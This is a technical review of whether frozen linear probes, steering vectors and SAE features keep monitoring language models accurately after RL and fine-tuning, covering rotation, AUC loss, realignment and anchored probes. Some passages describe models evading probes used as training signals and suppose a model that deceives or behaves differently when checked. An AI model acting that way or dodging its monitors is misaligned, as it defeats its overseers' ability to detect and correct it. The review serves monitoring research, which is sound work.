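Nabi found the largest reported rotation of a concept direction after GRPO while testing an assumption behind a training method called DiRL. Before RL begins, DiRL computes a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation, then uses it unchanged to guide exploration during the run. The cosine between old and new directions averaged 0.45 (0.453 for class means, 0.445 for logistic regression), but it varied widely across the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.173. Representation drift rose from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.511 at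 the last. The best refitted probe made about two errors in 400 prompts on the GRPO checkpoint, compared with one before GRPO.

Nabi scored only refitted probes, so the experiment shows a rotation but doesn't show that a frozen probe fails. The refitted probes' AUC of 1.00 is also weak evidence that a representation of reasoning survived. In an early version of the test, prompt length alone separated the two groups with 96.5% accuracy. Matching the prompts by length reduced that to 65%, but a word-frequency classifier still reached an AUC of 0.991, and the class-mean direction already scored about 0.992 at the first layer. Both checkpoints receive the same words, so a new probe can tell mathematics questions from trivia by their vocabulary, almost regardless of how training changed the later layers.

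It is also unclear whether RL caused the rotation. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* lists the GRPO checkpoint's starting model as Qwen3-0.6B, which had already been post-trained. Qwen separately publishes Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has only been pretrained. Nabi describes the comparison model as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either model. The page for one of Nabi's own GRPO runs, Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, lists Qwen3-0.6B as the "base model", so Nabi may be using "base" loosely in the comparison too. If the comparison used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the measured drift includes all of Qwen's post-training as well as the GRPO run.

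The size of the drift makes a mismatch more likely. Nabi's last-layer cosine is 0.49, even though the GRPO run was short. The run's final checkpoint is number 180, which normally means 180 updates, and accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56.3% to 60.7%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports activation cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between base models and much more heavily trained versions, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The RL checkpoints that Tsatsos tried stayed at 0.9998 or higher, which corresponds to a sideways movement of at most about 2% of the activation's length.

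These models are larger than Nabi's, and Tsatsos averaged activations over several tokens, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if 180 GRPO updates moved activations further than fine-tuning on 800,000 samples. One possible explanation is that the two models started from different weights. Another is that the custom implementation records the last layer before the final normalisation step while the standard code records it afterwards, which can lower the cosine even if the weights are the same. Running the original Qwen3-0.6B through the same code as the GRPO checkpoint would settle whether either is correct. Until then, the 0.45 is best treated as the difference between two related models rather than the effect of RL.

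### An RL run with both scores

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) provides the comparison that Nabi's experiment lacks. It studies binding, which means keeping track of which item belongs with which. Each prompt lists several entities with a one-word task for each, followed by distracting text, and ends with a question about one entity's task. A logistic-regression probe reads the activation at the last token of the question and predicts the correct task. Because the pairs are random on every trial, the probe cannot learn that a particular entity usually goes with a particular task.

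This frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 across public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a GRPO run that rewards correct programs. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell less, to 0.792, so refitting recovers about 8 of the 15 percentage points that the frozen probe lost.

This is direct evidence that reasoning RL can make a frozen probe less accurate. Part of the information moved, and part became harder to read, possibly because a model trained to write out its reasoning can retrieve the answer later and has less need to do so by the last token of the question. The frozen probe's accuracy was still far above chance, which is 12.5% with eight listed tasks and 16.7% with six. These scores are accuracies over many possible answers, so they can't be compared directly with the AUCs of yes-or-no safety probes. Binding is also a fairly mechanical property of the prompt, so the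 rates may not hold for a concept such as deception.

### How much a rotation lowers the AUC

Under some simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how much a given rotation degrades a frozen probe. Suppose each class in the trained model forms a Gaussian cloud with the same noise in every direction, and let the standard deviation of that noise be the unit of length. The class means are a distance $d$ apart along a unit vector $u$, which is the direction an ideal refitted probe would use. The frozen probe uses a unit vector $v$, whose cosine with $u$ is $c = v \cdot u$.

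1. The frozen probe gives an activation $h$ the score $v \cdot h$. The noise is the same in every direction, so within each class the score has a standard deviation of 1.
2. The mean scores of the two classes differ by $v \cdot (d\,u) = c\,d$. The rotation has shrunk the gap by a factor of $c$ and left the noise unchanged.
3. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $c\,d$ and variance $1 + 1 = 2$.
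4. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Cosine $c$ | AUC at $d = 2$ | AUC at $d = 4$ | AUC at $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.899 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.839 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
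| 0.45 | 0.738 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
| 0.17 | 0.595 | 0.685 | 0.765 |

At $d = 4$, a cosine of 0.45 lowers the AUC only from 0.998 to about 0.90, because well-separated classes can lose half their separation and still overlap only a little. The loss is much larger for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. If the developer resets the threshold so that 1% of negatives trigger an alarm, the monitor catches a share $\Phi(c\,d - 2.33)$ of positives. At $d = 4$, this share drops from 95% to 30% as the cosine falls from 1 to 0.45.

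The formula also gives a rough estimate of the frozen score, which Nabi did not report. An accuracy of 99.5% on the GRPO checkpoint implies a $d$ of about 5.2. The frozen AUC would then be about 0.95 at the average cosine and 0.74 at the lowest. So even if the rotation is entirely real, the old probe may have worked reasonably well at most layers. Nabi saved the activations of both checkpoints, so anyone with those files could check this without rerunning either model.

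The assumption most likely to fail is equal noise in every direction, because the variance of residual-stream activations differs greatly between directions. Take $d = 4$ and $c = 0.45$ again, and suppose the frozen direction has turned partly towards an axis unrelated to the concept. If the activations vary along that axis with a standard deviation of 5, the AUC is 0.61. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the AUC is 0.997. The same cosine is compatible with a nearly useless probe and with a nearly perfect one. When both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the formula becomes

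$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, v^{\top} \Sigma\, v}}\right),$$

which needs the noise along the frozen direction as well as the cosine.

Tsatsos tested the simple formula on real models by fitting a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applying it unchanged to the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and the instruction-tuned model made from that base. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If only the rotation mattered, the frozen probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the class separation in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98%, and their AUC differed from that on the base models by no more than 0.011. The formula therefore underestimated the remaining separation in all four families, as one would expect if the directions had turned partly towards axes along which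 prompts barely vary.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. These rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to safety. Nabi acknowledges the lack of such a control. The amount of rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC, which suggests that cosine similarity alone is not a reliable early warning.

Sampling noise can also lower the cosine, especially in a space with many dimensions. Under the formula's assumptions, with $d = 4$ and 1,024 dimensions, two class-mean directions computed from separate sets of 200 prompts per class would have a cosine of only about 0.61, even on the same checkpoint. Nabi avoided this problem by using the same prompts for both checkpoints. A team that collects fresh prompts after training could mistake sampling noise for a rotation.

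Other assumptions fail when training affects some examples more than others. RL on mathematics might move the activations of mathematical prompts and leave the rest in place, so that a single average cosine describes neither group. Training can also change $d$, so the formula must use the trained model's value.

### Failure rates after supervised updates

Duan provides the best evidence of how often frozen probes fail in practice, although none of the updates in that study is RL. Duan fitted probes at six layers of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeating each fit on five random subsamples of the training data. The probes covered four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and whether the model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after up to twelve updates per model. Each combination of model, property,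 update, layer and subsample is one cell, and 2,520 cells were complete.

Five of the updates were forms of quantization, and the other seven were supervised fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. Of those seven, three were adapters trained on general instructions, safe refusals or removing personal data from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a quantized model.

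| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC drops of 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantized weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

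The median fine-tuned cell lost less than 0.06, but nearly half the cells had a large drop. The damage was concentrated in certain combinations of property and layer, and depended heavily on the property. Across all updates, 57.1% of the personal-data probes had a large drop, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal.

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells are for quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. At least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for personal data must have had a large drop, compared with at most 12% for refusal. The personal-data probes were weaker to begin with (median AUC of 0.848, against 0.993 for refusal), and by the formula above, a weaker probe loses more AUC from the same moderate rotation. Another reason, which Duan suggests but did not test, is that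 personal data may depend on low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters also trained the models directly on text containing personal data.

The refusal probe uses XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Tsatsos trained the probes that survived distillation on the same dataset, so that encouraging result concerns the kind of probe that also held up best in Duan's benchmark. Tsatsos found similar stability on prompts from other sources, but the task was still to detect harmful requests. Neither result is much evidence of how well a probe for personal data would hold up.

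The benchmark contains less independent evidence than its 2,520 cells might suggest, because layers of one model and subsamples of one dataset tend to fail together, and merging an adapter made almost no difference. The fine-tuning results come from eight distinct fine-tuned models, four for each starting model. However, Duan trained safety adapters with three random seeds, and the median AUC changes differed by at most 0.024, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the pattern.

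Most of the losses came from movement in the model's representations. In 42 cells, a probe retrained on the updated model regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. By contrast, retraining recovered only about half in the Olmo RL run. In another check, which covered only 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost more than those that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). This difference matters for reasoning models, where a monitor would often have to read a long chain of thought.

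The failure rates in the table shouldn't be applied to reasoning RL. *RL's Razor* suggests that a short RL run changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, so the failure rates might be lower. A long run could change the model more than a LoRA update, which adds a low-rank matrix (rank 16 in this benchmark) to each weight matrix. The need to test each probe separately should carry over, since probes on the same updated model differed so much.

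In all these cases the drift was incidental, because nobody rewarded the model for avoiding the probe. If a developer uses a probe's output as a training signal, optimisation favours any change that improves the score, even one that leaves the unwanted behaviour intact. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models quickly evaded frozen probes in this way, although newly fitted probes could still detect the concept. Failure rates from incidental drift therefore don't predict how often a probe will fail after it has been used as a training target.

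### Realignment without labels

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It learns a mapping from the new model's activations to the old model's, then applies the old probe to the mapped activations.

1. Collect a set of ordinary prompts. They need no labels, and they should not overlap with the probe's test set.
2. Run each prompt $x_i$ through both models and record the activations at the probe's layer. This gives pairs $h_{\text{old}}(x_i)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x_i)$.
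3. Fit a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation as closely as possible to its old partner. A standard choice is regularised least squares:

$$A = \arg\min_{A} \sum_i \lVert A\,h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{old}}(x_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_F^2.$$

4. For every later input, run only the new model, multiply the activation by $A$ and apply the frozen probe to the result.
5. Check the repaired probe on labelled examples if any are available.

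The repair need not slow the monitor down, because $w \cdot (A h) = (A^{\top} w) \cdot h$. The developer can compute new probe weights $A^{\top} w$ once and discard the map $A$. If training had rotated every activation by $R$, the exact solution without regularisation would be $A = R^{\top}$, and the new weights would be $Rw$, the same as for a perfectly refitted probe. However, at a width of 3,584, as in 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the map has nearly 13 million entries, and determining them without regularisation would require at least 3,584 prompts.

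Duan tested realignment on 216 cells covering three fine-tuning updates. The probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair in 105 of them. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, including 51 for personal data and 27 for harmful requests. The criterion was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if the probe regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the two most damaged types of probe returned to about their original AUC. Personal-data probes recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and harmful-request probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. The probes got worse when Duan used a random rotation or matched activations from different prompts, so the repair depends on the true correspondence between the models.

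*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar success during continued training, where a linear map plus an offset restored the old probes in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half the drift, and the rest required stretching or mixing activations along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. This is another limit on any formula that describes drift by an angle alone. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a training objective that pulled activations towards their own reconstructions erased the content the probes had read. Freshly trained probes failed as well, although the model's ability to predict text was unchanged. Realignment cannot help in such a case because the content is no longer in the activations.

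Realignment faces additional problems in reasoning RL. The developer has to keep a working copy of the old model, at least until the map is ready. Repairing a probe that reads chains of thought would also require running the new model's long reasoning through the old model, which might never have written such text and might process it in unusual ways.

More importantly, the map is fitted to reproduce the old model's activations. That is the right target when the probe detects a property of the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, but a riskier one when the probe detects the model's own behaviour. If RL has taught the model to deceive in situations where the old model was honest, the old activations on those prompts are the wrong target. The fitting procedure treats such differences as errors to reduce, although a single linear map can't remove all of them. A repaired probe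 used to monitor deception therefore needs to be checked on labelled examples of the new model's behaviour, even though the repair itself uses no labels.

### Relative representations

A different approach builds the probe from the start so that a rotation cannot affect it. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, adapt an idea that Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. They choose a fixed set of a few hundred example inputs, called anchors, and describe every new input by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors:

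$$r(x) = \big[\angle(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \ldots,\; \angle(h(x), h(a_k))\big].$$

The probe learns from this list of angles. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model once, and the same frozen probe can then read the new model's angles. This step needs neither labels nor activations from the old model. Rotating all the activations leaves the angles unchanged, because $(Rh)\cdot(Ra) = h \cdot a$ and lengths stay the same, and so does multiplying them all by the same positive number. Adding a constant vector or stretching some directions changes the angles, so the method gives no exact protection against the drift that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* could not explain by rotation.

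In their main version, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles. This removes the need to choose a layer, although layers with longer activations count for more. The conversion lowers AUC only slightly when probes are trained and tested on the same model. For detecting unsafe responses, AUC was 0.949 with anchors and 0.965 with ordinary activations on one dataset, and 0.875 and 0.886 on another.

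Their main test was harder than a model update because they moved probes between independently trained models. Ordinary probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth. Anchored probes transferred well across a pool of six models, detecting unsafe responses with AUCs of 0.864 and 0.836 on the two datasets, after a calibration step that used other models to choose the best source probe. The relative loss from transfer was larger at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10% than in AUC.

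Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA. The all-layer anchored probes held up better than ordinary probes. They also held up better than single-layer anchored probes, so some of the benefit probably comes from combining layers rather than from the anchors. The updates were supervised, as in Duan's benchmark.

Anchored probes can also fail when retrained ones succeed. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct did little better than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, with an AUC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the first probe may have failed because GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its components, but their experiment could not separate this from other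 differences in architecture and training. Probes should transfer more easily when a single model is updated, since the new weights start from the old ones.

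## Directions that persist but change their effect

Realignment and anchored probes address directions that have moved. A direction can also stay roughly where it was while its effect on the model's behaviour changes. An old probe then gives the same readings as before, but those readings correspond to different behaviour.

### The backtracking vector

The clearest example is backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studied it in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by supervised fine-tuning of that base model on text curated with DeepSeek-R1. The case therefore shows what training can do to a direction, but it is not evidence that RL does it.

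The vector is a difference of means, but with an unusual choice of tokens and model.

1. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. The base model read the same text, and Ward and colleagues recorded its residual stream at layer 10 of 32.
3. They averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence.
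4. They subtracted the average over the corresponding positions for all sentences, whether or not the model backtracked there.

The early window matters because a vector taken from the word "Wait" itself might represent little more than that word. Ward and colleagues chose the window by trying many offsets and strengths, and the one they chose worked better than no offset.

Ward and colleagues found that adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model caused about as much backtracking as adding a vector built from the reasoning model's own activations. This took a moderate steering strength, since small ones had little effect. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which they take as a sign that both models share the representation. That is an angle of about 42 degrees, larger than the 17 to 35 degrees Tsatsos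 measured for safety directions, so the vectors' similar effects are better evidence of a shared representation than the cosine is.

The dose results are approximate because they come from counting the words "wait" and "hmm". When a keyword check classed sentences as backtracking, GPT-4o agreed for 63% of them without steering and 48% at the strongest dose. The researchers, reading for themselves, agreed for about 83%. Adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "Wait"s, though far fewer than the vector did, so part of the effect may be a general response to disturbance.

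Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the vector just makes the word "Wait" more likely. The logit lens multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They averaged the entries of $W_U v$ over all tokens containing "wait" or "but". For the base model's layer-10 vector, this average was not notably positive. Vectors from late layers scored higher but steered less well. Because the logit lens skips everything the later layers compute, the layer-10 result means that this vector must work through those layers.

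Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents a concept that tends to precede backtracking, and that fine-tuning repurposed it to trigger backtracking. This is plausible because signs of trouble in an argument help a model trained on text predict that the writer will change course. They have not identified the concept, and in a forum post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues report that tests of whether it is uncertainty were inconclusive. The direction is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it was active on many tokens throughout the reasoning model's text and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and they present the result as an existence proof.

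The base model may appear not to respond to the vector only because it was already very unlikely to write "Wait". Suppose the vector adds 3 to the log-odds of "Wait" in both models. This would raise a probability of 1% to 17%, but a probability of 0.001% to only 0.02%, which would be almost invisible in a word count. Fine-tuning would then have made backtracking more common in general without changing how the later layers use this direction. Measuring how much the vector changes the log-odds in each model, on the same text, would separate the two explanations.

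### Same reading, different behaviour

The usual checks on a frozen tool can completely miss a change in a direction's effect. In the extreme case, training changes only layers 11 to 32, so the layer-10 activations on any given text stay the same. Representation drift is 0, direction stability and CKA are 1, and every old probe and SAE at layer 10 scores exactly as before on that text.

The effect of adding a vector can still change. For a small dose $\alpha$, the log-odds of a behaviour shift by approximately

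$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the layer-10 activation. This gradient depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If training turns $g$ from perpendicular to $v$ to parallel with it, a useless steering vector becomes an effective one without moving at all.

This matters for probes because developers usually want a monitor to predict behaviour. Suppose a probe detects that a model is unsure of its last step, and a developer uses it to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The starting model carries on regardless, while the trained model goes back and corrects many of its mistakes. With invented numbers for 1,000 answers from each model:

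| | Flagged as unsure | Flagged and wrong | Unflagged and wrong | AUC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Trained model | 200 | 50 | 80 | 0.61 |

The probe detects uncertainty equally well in both models, but a flagged answer is now wrong 25% of the time instead of 60%. Refitting the probe to uncertainty labels would produce the same probe, and Duan's realignment would change nothing because the activations haven't moved. The developer has to label new answers as right or wrong and re-estimate how often flagged answers are wrong.

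A direction can also come to have more effect on behavior. A base model may represent whether someone is checking a piece of work only because that information helps it predict text. If RL led the model to behave differently when it is being checked, the score of a probe trained on the base model would begin to predict the model's behavior, even though the probe's accuracy on its original labels had not changed.

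### Rebuilding reasoning models from base-model vectors

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL also reuses existing mechanisms by trying to reproduce reasoning models by steering their base models. The ICML 2026 version covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, made by RL directly on Qwen2.5 base models. Four are DeepSeek's distilled models, and the last, QwQ-32B, had supervised training followed by RL.

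The method separates what a model does in a reasoning step from the decision about when to do it.

1. A small SAE sorts the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Calculation Steps".
2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector in the base model. They use positions where the two models prefer different next tokens, and adjust the vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token.
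3. To answer a new question, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes it alongside. Where their preferred tokens differ, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations and the matching vector steers the base model. A small network sets the dose.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that this hybrid recovers. It exceeds 100% if the hybrid is more accurate than the reasoning model, and is negative if steering makes the hybrid less accurate than the base model.

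| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out MATH questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Supervised | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
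| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The RL pairs recover 76% on average. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for supervised distillation, but the pairs in their table average 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely supervised pairs average about 8%. The cleanest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where the RL-trained and distilled models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. There, the RL pair recovers far more than the distilled pair on all three test sets.

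The researchers infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation adds or changes the steps themselves. Their control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B are evidence that the vectors matter. On GSM8K and MATH500 combined, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both models. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random positions lowered recovery to −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger.

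Almost none of the gap closed for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even though Ward and colleagues had found a closely related direction in both models. This result fits the backtracking experiment on the same pair of models. A shared direction doesn't help a base model much if the model's later layers don't turn it into the right behaviour.

Recovery averages 76% but varies with model size. On the two sets of MATH questions, which are harder than those in GSM8K, it falls from 95% or more at 0.5 billion parameters to between 49% and 60% at 7 and 32 billion. The small model also had a smaller gain to recover. On MATH500, RL raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 27% to 37% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 61% to 96%. Existing mechanisms therefore account for about half of a substantial gain in the larger models. The rest may come from new mechanisms, or a few vectors at one layer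 may be too limited to recover it.

The hybrid needs the trained reasoning model running alongside it at every step, so the base model is not reasoning well on its own. The base and hybrid models received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to work step by step, so prompting may explain some of the gap. The researchers also trained the vectors to imitate the finished reasoning model, so the high recovery rates don't show that a steering vector fitted before RL, without that target, would still work.

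### Steering vectors trained by RL

RL can also train a steering vector directly. Training uses ordinary RL with a checker but freezes every original weight and changes only one vector per layer. The model adds each layer's vector to the residual stream at every token, whatever the question. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with RL on all weights in four Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In 16 comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, models with trained vectors scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above models trained with full RL.

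Those scores make RL's contribution to reasoning look larger than it was. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K with vectors, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 51.9% for the same base model without steering. In the vector study, an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box, so formatting probably accounts for much of the apparent improvement, as it did in the run by Du and colleagues.

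Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, repeated the comparison on six mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full RL raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 43.8%, and the vectors raised it to 42.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full RL raised it from 11.7% to 26.4%, and the vectors raised it to 25.8%. The Qwen vectors contain about 100,000 numbers, while the model has roughly 7 billion weights.

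Here too, part of the gain has little to do with new reasoning. The untrained Qwen model's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 24.8% when the model always chose its most likely next token instead of sampling. Training only the last layer's vector closed half the gap to full RL, mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Vectors trained at earlier layers gave larger gains that the researchers could not explain by a single word.

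In the most recent study, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with full RL, then trained fixed vectors in each starting model to imitate its RL-trained version. On most tasks, which included science, programming and instruction following as well as mathematics, one vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain. When the vectors imitated teachers not trained by RL, steering did much worse, and in some settings the model collapsed. Recovery also fell as the teacher's outputs diverged further from the starting model's. Longer training could produce such a divergence, so the 85% figure may not hold for long RL runs.

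A fixed vector has a simple effect on a frozen probe at the layer where it is added. If $\delta$ is the vector, the probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) = w \cdot h + w \cdot \delta.$$

Every score on a given text moves by the same amount, so the monitor needs only a new alarm threshold. At later layers the shift is less uniform. In the Qwen model, the shifts at different tokens were still closely aligned one layer after the vector was added (each had a cosine of at least 0.8 with their average), but in deeper layers the cosine fell to about 0.3 in some cases. Full RL can reach similar accuracy through different internal changes, so the exact result applies only to models trained with fixed vectors.

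Similar effects can come from very different directions. Vectors trained at most layers give broadly similar accuracy, yet the shift that an early-layer vector causes in later layers is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a science benchmark, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth 62.0%. But when Sinii and colleagues trained perpendicular replacements at two middle layers of the Qwen model, neither matched the original. Still, a low cosine between an old steering vector and a newly fitted one does not prove that the old one has stopped working.

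The vectors found by Cai and colleagues also lie almost entirely outside the directions of highest variance. Only 1% to 2% of their squared length falls within the top tenth of principal components, compared with 10% for a random direction. CKA gives low-variance directions little weight, so it could easily miss the changes that produced the better reasoning.

### Moving vectors between related models

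Sinii and colleagues also tested transfer in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by adding vectors trained on one model to a related model of the same size. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as from vectors trained on the recipient itself.

| Family | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned to base | Base to mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
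| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | – |

More than half the benefit remained after transfer from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, which is the case closest to what a developer does with a frozen steering vector. Less of it remained in models specialised for mathematics. The worst transfer, from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to the instruction-tuned one, lowered accuracy and scored −0.34.

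The asymmetry is further evidence that a vector's effect depends on the model that receives it. The cosine similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so neither it nor any other symmetric measure could predict both 0.94 and 0.38 for the same pair. Some of the difference may come from steering strength, which the test did not vary. None of the recipient models in this experiment had gone through a full reasoning-RL run. Tests of reflection-suppressing vectors on long-trained models help to fill that gap.

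### How far the "when, not how" view extends

The view that RL mostly changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms has reasonable support for short runs on small models, where vectors that cannot add much new computation reproduce a large part of the gain. But the fixed vectors are the same at every token and contain no information about timing, so the frozen layers after them must already respond differently in different contexts. Adding a constant vector might, for instance, lower the threshold at which the model checks its work.

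Results from late layers fit this explanation. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors work poorly near the output, where few layers remain to process them. Letting a single vector's strength vary from token to token improved accuracy at all four late layers they tested.

The evidence is weaker for larger models and longer training. Most of these experiments use models of at most 14 billion parameters, and the one at 32 billion leaves 40% to 51% of the gain on MATH questions unexplained. Mathematics is also a favourable test of the hypothesis, because base models were trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and already solve many of the test questions. Cai and colleagues did not test agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many turns and the base model may have much less relevant behaviour to draw on.

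The contrast with distillation in the nine-pair experiment doesn't rule out that long RL creates new mechanisms. The distilled models imitate text curated with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had itself gone through extensive RL. If their base models lack some of the mechanisms behind that text, R1 may have had them from pretraining or acquired them during its own RL, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

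If RL reuses existing mechanisms, it is less likely to rebuild the representations that old probes read, which should help those probes stay accurate. But it also means that the model uses the same representations differently after RL, so a developer who learned from the starting model what a high score predicts may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate probe.

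## Features and probes followed through RL runs of up to 2,400 steps

Most of the comparisons so far use only two checkpoints, one from before training and one from after, so they show how much accuracy a tool lost but not when. If the damage stops after the first few dozen updates, a tool that still works after a short run will probably still work after a long one. If it accumulates steadily, a good result after 250 steps is poor evidence about 25,000. Of three relevant studies, two measured several checkpoints within a run. The third checked an SAE only at the start and end, but it used the kind of SAE that a developer would reuse.

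### One dictionary for 13 checkpoints

Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, for a total of 13 from step 0 to step 600. They call their method Fixed-SAE Track.

1. Give every checkpoint the same prompts, and record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of each prompt.
2. Pool the activations from all checkpoints, subtract the pooled mean and divide by the pooled root-mean-square size.
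3. Train one TopK SAE on the pool and freeze it.
4. Encode each checkpoint's activations with this SAE, and average each feature over the prompts.

If $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is the strength of feature $f$ on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and there are $N$ prompts, the average strength and the drift of the feature are

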